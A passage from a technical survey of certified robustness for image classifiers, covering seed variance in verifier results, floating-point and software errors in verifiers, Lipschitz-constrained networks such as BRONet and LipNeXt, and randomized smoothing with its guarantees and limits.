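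They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, with identical settings except for the seed, and stopped each when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They trained ten more to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, stopping at 84%. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to certify each network on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. The table shows the results at some of the radii, with standard deviations in percentage points.

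| Images | ℓ∞ radius | Average certified | Spread between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 |

The accuracy of the MNIST networks varied by only 0.057 points, but at a radius of 0.007 the best seed had certificates for 83 more images than the worst.

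The 29-point spread between seeds could come from a difference of only about 0.001 in the radius they can typically certify, or about a seventh of that radius. Between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, the average share of certified MNIST images falls by about 30 points for every 0.001. Le and Cao chose radii in the range where the average drops from high to low, so small differences have a large effect. A timeout also counts as a missing certificate, so the spread partly reflects how easy the networks are to verify.

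Le and Cao compare the spread with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, the largest of which range from 2 to 10 points. They are right to criticise the papers for giving no confidence intervals, but their comparison is weak. The ten networks had ordinary training, whereas the papers mostly concern networks designed or trained for certification, at different radii. The experiment does not show whether such networks vary as much between seeds.

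The researchers also split the 100 images into halves and checked whether seeds that did well on one half did well on the other. For MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97, but for the Mars photographs it fell as low as 0.31. Chance may explain much of the low figure, because each half had only 50 images and the differences between seeds were smaller. Variation between seeds affects claims that one training method is better than another, but an individual certificate is valid whatever the seed because it concerns one finished network.

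### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

The proof for the two-neuron network uses exact arithmetic, but programs usually run networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. Adding 1 to 100 million in this format gives 100 million, because the next number that can be stored is 100,000,008. A program therefore computes (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ as 0, but 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) as 1. If a score gap were the sum of these terms, a correct proof could guarantee a gap of 1 while the program computed a tie.

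Ordinary networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, and their rounding errors matter only where the gap between two scores is tiny. The smallest gap in the two-neuron example, 0.5, is much larger than these errors. But a search for the largest radius that a verifier can prove ends where the smallest gap is close to zero, so certificates for that radius are the most vulnerable to rounding errors.

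Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that this is a practical weakness. Le and Cao report that the pair developed an efficient way to find inputs that violate a supposedly proven claim, and a way to construct networks that exploit the errors of incomplete verifiers. The second method is especially relevant if a network's supplier benefits from its passing a test. Le and Cao also report that Manino and colleagues (2025) built a set of test problems aimed at floating-point errors and found that 3% of verifiers' verdicts were wrong. Results from the 2025 competition showed that the same verification can give different results on different hardware.

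Rounding also makes it difficult to decide which verifier is right. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the input limits by up to a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one verifier could correctly prove robustness inside the ball while another received credit for a counterexample just outside it. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie strictly within the ball and recalculated its output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output met the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier received its points, but the example did not count as evidence against another verifier's proof. The organisers acknowledge that the outcome in very close cases can still depend on the program that runs the network.

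Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted one wrong answer by α,β-CROWN, none by Vibecheck, 58 by nnenum and 94 by NeuralSAT. The count includes invalid counterexamples, so not every wrong answer is a false proof.

False proofs are harder to notice. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the overall winner proved 123. ACT may have been right, but the proposers had removed the images on which attacks could fool the classifier, so there was little chance of exposing a false proof. Another set of 60 problems addresses this by deliberately including counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. On that set, NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave one.

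To guard against rounding errors, a verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its own rounding never makes a bound too tight. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, is designed to be sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but its developers do not claim this for graphics processors, which are much faster. One can also reject any proof whose smallest gap is below a proven limit on the network's rounding error. The certificate in the two-neuron example would still hold if that limit were 0.001. A stricter solution, suggested by the work of Manino and colleagues, is to verify the network as software, including its floating-point operations.

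A verifier could also write out its proof for a separate, simpler program to check. NeuralSAT's developers have worked on such proofs, and the competition's organisers hope to require them eventually. Checking the proofs would catch many errors in verifiers, and the checker would be much easier to inspect than a verifier. But if the checker reasons about real numbers, someone still has to show that rounding in the deployed program cannot close the remaining gap.

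## Networks built with a known Lipschitz bound

A verifier may spend many minutes on one image because it has to work out how a trained network behaves throughout a ball around that image. Almost all of this work is unnecessary if the network's design already limits how fast its scores can change. A single run of the network then gives both the predicted class and a certified radius.

### From a margin to a radius

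Let F(x) be the list of class scores, and let K be its Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 distance. If the input moves by r, the list of scores moves by at most K·r. To change the answer, a rival's score has to catch up with the winning score. Suppose the winning score falls by a and the rival's rises by b. The list of scores then moves by at least √(a² + b²), so this length is at most K·r. The gap closes by a + b, which is never more than √2 times that length. It therefore shrinks by at most √2·K·r, and the answer is constant at every distance below

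margin / (√2·K).

Papers on such networks usually report results at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, about 0.14. With K = 1, certifying a prediction at that radius requires a margin of √2 × 0.141, or 0.20. A radius of 108/255 requires a margin of 0.60, and a radius of 1 requires 1.41. The smallest of these radii does not cover raising every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255, the smallest step its 8-bit format can store.

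The certified radius depends only on the ratio of margin to K, because doubling all scores doubles both. In the comparison by Brau and colleagues described in the background section, ResNet-56's margin of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. That is a drop of about 146 per unit of distance, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 146/√2, or about 100. The other network is 1-Lipschitz, so its certified radius of 0.24 corresponds to a margin of 0.34. This margin is one-thirtieth of the ResNet's, but the certified radius is more than three times the distance to the ResNet's actual boundary.

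### Why layer bounds multiply to useless numbers

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant K is NP-hard, but multiplying the Lipschitz constants of its layers gives an upper bound on K. For a linear layer, this constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector.

The product of the layers' norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because it is computed as if every layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer also stretched most. For example, one layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next might halve the first and double the second. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 4. After ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1 and the product is about a million. With K set to a million,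 a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.000007.

Dividing every weight matrix by its norm brings the product of the norms down to 1, but it can shrink some directions so much that the information they carry is practically lost. A layer that scaled one direction by 2 and another by ½ now preserves the first and shrinks the second to a quarter. Ten such layers shrink the second direction by a factor of about a million.

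### Orthogonal layers

An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects its input, so it preserves every distance. In a network of any depth, the product of the orthogonal layers' norms is exactly 1, and these layers don't shrink the input in any direction. Many designs also replace the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with a unit that sorts values in pairs. Sorting keeps both values, so it preserves the vector's norm.

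Ordinary training steps would soon make an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, solve this in their network BRONet by training an unrestricted matrix V and using

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

as the layer's weights. This W reverses the part of the input that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the perpendicular part alone, so it preserves length for any V with independent columns. If V is the single column (1, 1), for example, W turns (3, 1) into (−1, −3). For convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image, BRONet first takes a Fourier transform and then applies one such reflection at each frequency.

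In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) train the orthogonal matrices directly. Each training step multiplies a matrix by a small rotation, approximated by the first few terms of a series. After every pass through the data, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, flips the sign of its values. Instead of using convolutions, their network, LipNeXt, therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85% to 62%.

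### Training for larger margins

A 1-Lipschitz network can issue valid certificates with radii close to zero, so its training has to reward margins. One common method subtracts a fixed offset, typically √2·K·ε for a target radius ε, from the correct label's score before computing the loss. The correct label's original score then has to exceed every other score by more than the offset. Another method, GloRo, adds an extra label that means "not certified" and gives it the runner-up's score plus √2·K·ε. A real label scores highest exactly when the certified radius reaches ε, so ordinary training with this extra label also increases the certified radii.

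Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot give every training image a large margin. Their loss reduces the influence of images that already have large margins, so that training focuses on the others. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the median certified radius was 0.284 with this loss and 0.258 with the standard one.

Training for a larger radius reduces ordinary accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained the same two-billion-parameter network on ImageNet for two radii. It classified 57.0% of the test images correctly when trained for a radius of 36/255, but only 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. A similar trade-off appears on CIFAR-10 between BRONet and AOL, an older network trained to favour large radii. At a radius of 108/255, AOL certifies 49.0% of images and BRONet 42.5%, but AOL classifies only 71.6% correctly, ten points fewer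 than BRONet.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The next table gives the two papers' results on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages of test images, and the last three columns show certified robust accuracy at each ℓ2 radius.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Correct | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
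| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

When LipNeXt was trained without generated images, quadrupling its size improved ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to robust overfitting, which they trace to the small dataset. With generated images, the larger network had higher certified accuracy at every radius. Doubling its size again added 4.5 points of ordinary accuracy but only 0.9 points of certified accuracy at radius 108/255.

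These percentages are much higher than the 35% certified at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 in the previous section, but that radius allows far larger changes. Altering every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.7, four times the largest radius in the table.

On ImageNet, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is considerably lower. LiResNet, in the table below, is an earlier network whose training penalises a large Lipschitz constant.

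| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Radius | Correct | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 36/255 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 1 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
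| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At a radius of 36/255, the largest LipNeXt certifies only half a point more than BRONet with generated images, although it has 23 times as many parameters. Le and Cao list both papers among those that report no confidence intervals, so a difference this small could be due to the random seed. Hu and colleagues also report an 8-point improvement at a radius of 1, but this is over LiResNet, which is about 40 times smaller. Their table has no BRONet result at this radius.

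Hu and colleagues tested the effect of size separately on 400 of ImageNet's classes, at a radius of 1. Widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, which multiplies the parameters by 16, raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. The first doubling of width added 3.3 points and the second added 3.8, so the gain had not begun to shrink. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width of 2,048 channels helped much less, raising certified accuracy from 26.2% to 26.8%.

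### What a small Lipschitz constant rules out

Requiring a small Lipschitz constant excludes hardly any classifier, so it does not by itself make a network too simple for a hard task. If a network has Lipschitz constant K, dividing all its scores by K makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its answers or certified radii. Any two-class classifier can also be represented by a 1-Lipschitz score, which is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, with a minus sign on one side. Brau and colleagues note that the certified radius for this score equals the true distance to the boundary.

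A classifier needs scores that are steep relative to its margins only if its boundary has to pass close to the inputs. The boundary does not have to do so if the classes are separated by at least s. The earlier construction for separated classes scores each class by minus the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class. These scores are 1-Lipschitz and give a margin of at least s at every input of a class.

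It is harder to show that networks made of constrained layers can represent such functions. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that norm-limited layers with ordinary ReLU units cannot represent even the absolute value |x| at its full slope. A residual layer, which adds a correction to its own input, can do so. The layer

x − τWᵀ·max(0, Wx + b)

is 1-Lipschitz if τ lies between 0 and 2 divided by the square of W's norm. With W = −1, b = 0 and τ = 2, it computes x + 2·max(0, −x), which is |x|.

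Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove that networks of such layers can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired, on any closed and bounded set of inputs. One of their proofs relies on a theorem by Anil, Lucas and Grosse, who had used it to show the same for networks with sorting units. The idea behind the theorem is to build the approximation in three steps, for a permitted error η:

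1. For any two inputs, find a network that agrees with the target function at both. This is possible because the target's two values differ by no more than the distance between the inputs.
2. Fix one input and take the minimum of finitely many such networks that all match the target there. With a suitable choice, the result still matches at that input and nowhere exceeds the target by more than η.
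3. Take the maximum of finitely many of these minima, built around different inputs. The result is within η of the target everywhere.

The argument works only if the networks can compute the maximum and minimum of two other networks, which residual layers can do in much the same way as they compute |x|. In their first theorem, Murari and colleagues allow any width and do not separately limit the norm of the first linear map, which makes such networks awkward to train. In their second theorem, they add norm-limited linear maps between the residual layers and get the same result at a fixed width.

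Both theorems concern functions with one output, but a classifier with ten labels has ten scores. Brau and colleagues write that the general case of several outputs is still open, while Murari and colleagues state that their first result extends to it. For separated classes, the single-output theorem is enough if a separate network computes each score. Each score then changes by at most r when the input moves by r, so the gap between two scores changes by at most 2r, and the certified radius is half the margin. The margin is at least s, so the radius is at least s/2, which is the largest radius that two inputs with different labels at distance s can both have. Approximating each score to within η reduces the radius by at most η.

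The theorems do not limit the size such a network might need, or show that training would find it. Lai and colleagues support their claim of limited capacity with an inequality, but it is uninformative for images. The inequality bounds the network's capacity to fit a given margin by K times the average length of the inputs, divided by that margin. An image with all values at 0.5 has a length of 28, so for K = 1 and a margin of 0.2 the bound is about 140, whereas the loss in question never exceeds 1. The better evidence is experimental and comes from Hu and colleagues, who report that earlier Lipschitz networks often underfit even CIFAR-100.

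### Attention layers

Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It weights the parts of an input, called tokens, by scores computed from products of the tokens, so its slope grows with the size of the tokens. For three tokens with values t, s and −s, the simplest attention layer's output for the first token is an average of the three values with weights proportional to exp(t²), exp(ts) and exp(−ts). At t = 0, the slope of this output with respect to t is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100.

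Dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if the size of the tokens is bounded, but the constant may still be very large. Some researchers have replaced the dot products with squared distances, which gives a finite constant that grows with sequence length. Others have used a scaled cosine similarity. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt borrows ideas from transformer-era designs but has no attention layers.

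### When the constant is too small

If a program underestimates the Lipschitz constant K by half, it doubles every certified radius, and some of the certificates may be false. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports such errors in the published code for GloRo.

Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with an accuracy of 98.45%. They then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer, which does not meaningfully change the true Lipschitz constants. The code that computes these constants had a bug that made its results far too small for layers with tiny weights. It therefore counted 98.42% of the test digits as correctly classified and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified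 digits. Someone who publishes a network could use this bug to make the network appear robust.

Because of a second bug, in the final check, the code certified the answer at any radius if all scores were equal, although a margin of zero certifies nothing. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score zero. In a third error, rounding made the computed constant exactly zero when the weights were extremely small.

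Power iteration, the usual way to compute a layer's norm, gives a value that is too low even when the code has no bugs. It starts with a random vector, repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM, where M is the weight matrix, and reports how much M lengthens the result. The norm is the largest possible lengthening, so no vector can give a value above it. Tobler and colleagues therefore use Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces M by MᵀM. At each stage, it takes the square root of the sum of the current matrix's squared entries, which is never below that matrix's norm. It then takes roots of this value to undo the repeated squaring, which gives an upper bound on the layer's norm.

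For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, the true norm is 2:

| Steps | Power iteration from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Stopping Gram iteration early makes a certificate smaller than necessary, but the certificate still holds. Power iteration can also fail completely. If it started from the vector (0, 1), it would return 1 no matter how many steps it ran.

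Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about what a program does. The program calculates with exact fractions, and the proof shows that its bounds are never too low, assuming a few standard facts about matrices. On an MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, the program certified 95.74% of the test answers, almost as many as the 95.76% certified by the unverified code. Attacks showed that the share of answers that are truly robust could be at most 1.72 points higher.

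The verified program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. On CIFAR-10, its best network classified 57.7% of images correctly and had a certified robust accuracy of 35.95% at a perturbation radius of 0.141, about half of what BRONet achieved without generated training images. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain.

Networks with orthogonal layers can be certified without estimating K, but the certificates rely on the matrices being orthogonal in practice. Lai and colleagues point out that two earlier constructions can fail to produce orthogonal matrices, one because it cuts off an infinite series and the other because its numerical method becomes unstable. LipNeXt trains in a number format with only two to three significant digits, and Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of its constant therefore depends on the arithmetic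 of the whole pipeline. If each of 100 layers stretches distances by 0.1%, K may be as high as 1.105, and radii computed with K = 1 may be 10% too large. One safeguard would be to compute an upper bound on the norm of every finished matrix, for example by Gram iteration, and use the product of these bounds in place of 1.

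## Certificates from averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. It does not restrict the network's layers or analyse its weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest radius that this procedure can guarantee with Gaussian noise, improving on two earlier guarantees. At the time, no other certified method worked on full-size ImageNet photographs.

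### Counting votes

The classifier inside the procedure is the base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often when every value of the input x receives independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that f returns the winning label A on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g keeps the answer A for every change with an ℓ2 length below

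R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −2.33, so the radius is about 1.16.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate A.
2. Run f on a fresh, much larger set of copies, often 100,000, and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower bound on pA that holds with a chosen confidence, usually 99.9%. About 99,100 votes out of 100,000 give a bound of 0.99.
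4. If the bound is above ½, use it for pA and set pB to 1 − pA, its largest possible value. The radius is then σΦ⁻¹(pA). Otherwise, abstain.

The last step is safe but can make the radius much smaller when several labels share the remaining votes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) notes that this simplified radius never exceeds the one from the full formula. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.6 and pB = 0.1, it is 0.13 instead of 0.38. The full formula requires an upper bound on every rival's share, and the standard correction divides the permitted failure probability among all the classes (1,000 for ImageNet). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives a method that typically has to correct for only three to five classes, with no extra runs of the network.

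### The worst possible base classifier

The formula depends on f only through its vote shares at x, so the proof works by finding, among base classifiers with these shares, the one that loses the most votes for A when the input moves a distance r.

Moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Points behind x become less likely and points ahead of it more likely, and only the position along the line of the move determines by how much. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, f loses the most votes if it answers A everywhere behind a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, and something else in front of it. The rest of the proof takes place on a line:

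1. Along the line of the move, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. A vote share of pA puts the boundary at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) ahead of x.
2. After the move, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(pA) − r ahead, so A's share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ).
3. By the same argument, the runner-up's share rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ).
4. A stays ahead as long as its share is larger, which is the case for every r below R.

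In the example, A keeps at least 91% of the votes after a change of length 0.5 and at least 63% after a change of length 1. Its guaranteed share falls to 50% at length 1.16.

No method that uses only the vote shares can certify a larger ball, because for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with these shares has a smoothed answer that changes. For a linear base classifier, smoothing changes no answers, and R equals the distance to the decision boundary.

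Other researchers soon published a second derivation, which connects smoothing to Lipschitz networks. If h(x) is the vote share of a label at x, then Φ⁻¹(h(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier. Moving the input a distance r therefore shrinks the gap between two such scores by at most 2r/σ, which gives the same radius.

The formula needs each label's share of all the noisy copies. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* reports an audit of AuditVotes, a method that discards some votes before counting. The method's theorem uses a label's share of the remaining votes, but its proof concerns the share of all votes. Suppose half of the votes remain, with 99% of them for A and 1% for B. The shares of all votes are then 49.5% and 0.5%. With σ = 0.5, these give a radius of 0.64, while the shares of the remaining votes give 1.16.

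### The price of confidence

At the usual setting, each certificate has a failure probability of at most 0.1%. Hu and colleagues, whose LipNeXt gives certificates without random sampling, argue that even this rate makes smoothing unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute, and that lowering it would require many more noisy copies.

Certifying every training image at once reduces the radius only moderately, at least when the vote is unanimous. If all n noisy copies are classified as A, the lower bound on pA is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted failure probability. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the radius is 3.81σ. For all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to have valid certificates simultaneously with 99.9% confidence, it is enough to set α to one in 50 million for each image. A unanimous vote then gives a radius of 3.57σ, and using 2.6 times as many copies would restore the original radius.

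Certifying a larger multiple of σ requires far more noisy copies of the input. A radius of 5σ takes about 24 million copies, even if f gives the same answer everywhere. In practice, each noise level therefore has a maximum radius, and certifying a larger radius requires a larger σ.

Predicting a label without certifying it takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies and σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' system answered in 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph. It abstained on 12% of the photographs because the top label's lead was too small to confirm the winner. With 1,000 copies it abstained on 4%, and with 10,000 on 1%. An attacker can force more abstentions by moving an input almost to the edge of its certified ball, where the winning label still leads, but by too little for a sample of votes to confirm.

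### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The base classifier f may still make errors very close to x, provided they are too rare among the noisy copies to change the vote's outcome. Running f just once on the original image therefore gives no guarantee.

The proof makes no assumption about the network's design, its training data or the distribution of inputs, so it holds at training points as it does anywhere else. Certifying all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take almost nine days on one GPU, at the 15 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues report.

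These certificates are compatible with concentration of measure because they prove only that g is stable. Its errors can still lie close to many inputs, which then receive small radii or none. For the 500-dimensional sphere with a 1% error rate, the mean distance to the nearest error is at most 0.10. If a correctly classified input lies at that distance from an error and the true label is constant between them, then with two labels and σ = 0.5, pA is at most 58%, so the base classifier is almost undecided under the noise.

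### Removing the noise before classifying

On photographs, the noise is much larger than the changes the certificate covers. With σ = 0.5 and 150,528 values per image, the noise moves an image by about 194 in ℓ2 distance, while the certified radius is around 1. An ordinary network is not trained on such noisy images and classifies them badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on images with added noise.

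Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined two existing networks instead. A diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, cleans each noisy copy, and a standard classifier labels the result. Together they form the base classifier, so the theorem applies regardless of how well the diffusion model removes the noise.

The method runs the diffusion model for a single step, although the model normally takes many steps to generate a picture. The usual many-step process adds fresh noise at every step and tends to invent details that can change the picture's class. A many-step process without added noise avoided this problem. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, it raised one classifier's accuracy from 36% to 54%, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per noisy copy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) proposes another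 many-step design, which adapts the noise removal as it proceeds.

Two papers from 2025 tried to improve the results at larger radii:

- Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to represent a picture in nearly the same way at different noise levels. It classifies a noisy copy in one run, without a separate step to remove the noise.
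- Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level for each input. An attacker's change could alter this choice, so a second smoothed classifier makes it and certifies that it stays constant. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the failure probabilities add up.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent at each ℓ2 radius. An abstention counts as a failure.

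| Smoothed classifier | Noisy copies | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images, 2019 | 100,000 | 67.0 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 |
| Diffusion model and classifier, 2022 | 10,000 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| Single network, 2025 | 100,000 | 77.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
| Noise level chosen per input, 2025 | 10,000 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

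The first three rows give the best result at each radius among several noise levels, so no single classifier achieves all the results in any of these rows. The last row is for a single system.

At radius 1, even the 2022 result is more than twice the 22.4% that the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt achieves, but LipNeXt needs one run of the network per certificate instead of thousands.

Lei and colleagues report that their network outperforms the diffusion method at every radius, but they compare it with their own rerun of that method, which used a weaker classifier. Their network beats the originally published figures only at radii 1.5 and 2.0, by two to three points. They tested it on 500 images, so differences this small could be due to chance.

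The clearer advantage of Lei and colleagues' method is speed. It certified one photograph in 1 minute 41 seconds with 100,000 noisy copies, and a smaller version took 6 seconds with 10,000. On the same hardware, their rerun of the diffusion method took almost four minutes with 10,000 copies, and a variant with more steps and repeated voting took 52 minutes. The 2019 method took 110 seconds with 100,000 copies on an older processor.

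Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 9% to 17% at radii from 0.5 to 1.5 over an earlier method that also varies the noise. But in their own tests, the diffusion method with a fixed σ of 0.5 certified more images than theirs at all three radii (52.4% at radius 1). It certified none at radius 2, which exceeds the maximum certifiable radius for that noise level and number of copies. Choosing the noise per input therefore helps mainly when one system has to cover a wide range of radii. On CIFAR-10, it raised the time per certificate from 14 to 23 seconds.

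### Attempts to avoid the sampling

According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images with 100,000 noisy copies each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. The paper proposes training a second network to predict the vote shares, then using held-out images to calibrate how far to trust its predictions. Such calibration usually gives a guarantee for a stated share of inputs from the same source as the held-out images. This is weaker than a guarantee for a particular image, and it may not hold for images an attacker has altered.

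*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network around the input, which makes certification almost ten times faster. It also reports a certified accuracy of 81% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3 (the sum of the absolute changes), compared with at most 29% for the earlier methods it lists. Such a large improvement needs careful checking. The smoothing theorem requires a lower bound on the true vote share, so the radii are valid only if there is also a bound on the approximation error.

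### The limit for ℓ∞ changes

If none of an image's d values changes by more than r, the ℓ2 length of the change is at most r√d. Dividing a certified ℓ2 radius by √d therefore gives a valid ℓ∞ radius. For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072, the radius of 1.16 from the worked example becomes 0.021, or a little over five storage steps. For an ImageNet photograph with d = 150,528, it becomes 0.0030, or about three quarters of a step.

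Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would suit other distances. This proved right for the ℓ1 distance and for changes to a limited number of values. For ℓ∞, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that no distribution avoids the dependence on dimension. Suppose that smoothing with some distribution guarantees the following for every base classifier: wherever the winning label leads by more than a share Δ of the votes, the answer is constant within ℓ∞ distance ε. The mean squared noise, averaged over the d values, is then at least

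ε²d(1 − Δ)/(800Δ²).

For a fixed ε, the typical size of the noise must therefore grow like √d. The proof has four steps:

1. Shifting the noise by any permitted change v must be hard to detect. If some set of noise patterns became less likely by more than Δ after the shift, a base classifier could answer A on that set, with some random answers to balance the vote. Label A would then lead by more than Δ at x but lose its lead at x + v.
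2. The longest permitted changes add ε to some values and subtract it from the others, so their length is ε√d. Along such a direction, any interval of length ε√d can hold at most a share Δ of the noise, since otherwise the shift would be detectable. The noise must therefore spread over a distance of order ε√d/Δ.
3. Many such directions are perpendicular to each other. With four values, (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) are an example. In general, at least d/2 perpendicular directions of nearly this kind exist, and by Pythagoras' theorem their squared spreads add up to a total of order ε²d²/Δ². Sharing this among d values gives the bound.
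4. To show that the noise is not confined to a few values, remove the value with the most noise and repeat the argument on the rest. This shows that at least 99% of the values need noise of this order.

Gaussian noise with the radius divided by √d requires the same growth, so Blum and colleagues conclude that this simple method is almost optimal.

The constant in the theorem is too small to rule out much for today's images. For ε = 8/255 and Δ = 0.5, the theorem requires typical noise of at least 0.09 when d = 3,072 and 0.61 when d = 150,528. Gaussian smoothing needs σ = 2.6 and σ = 18, respectively, to give the same guarantee.

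Blum and colleagues also conclude that the noise must eventually drown out the useful information in an image, but this does not follow if the extra values come from higher resolution. Enlarging a picture from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels turns each pixel into a block of 49. Averaging over a block reduces the noise by a factor of seven, so the larger picture can have seven times as much noise added without losing more information. Since √d also grows by a factor of seven, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Cohen and colleagues use a similar argument to show that certified ℓ2 radii can grow with resolution.

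### Certificates that use more than the votes

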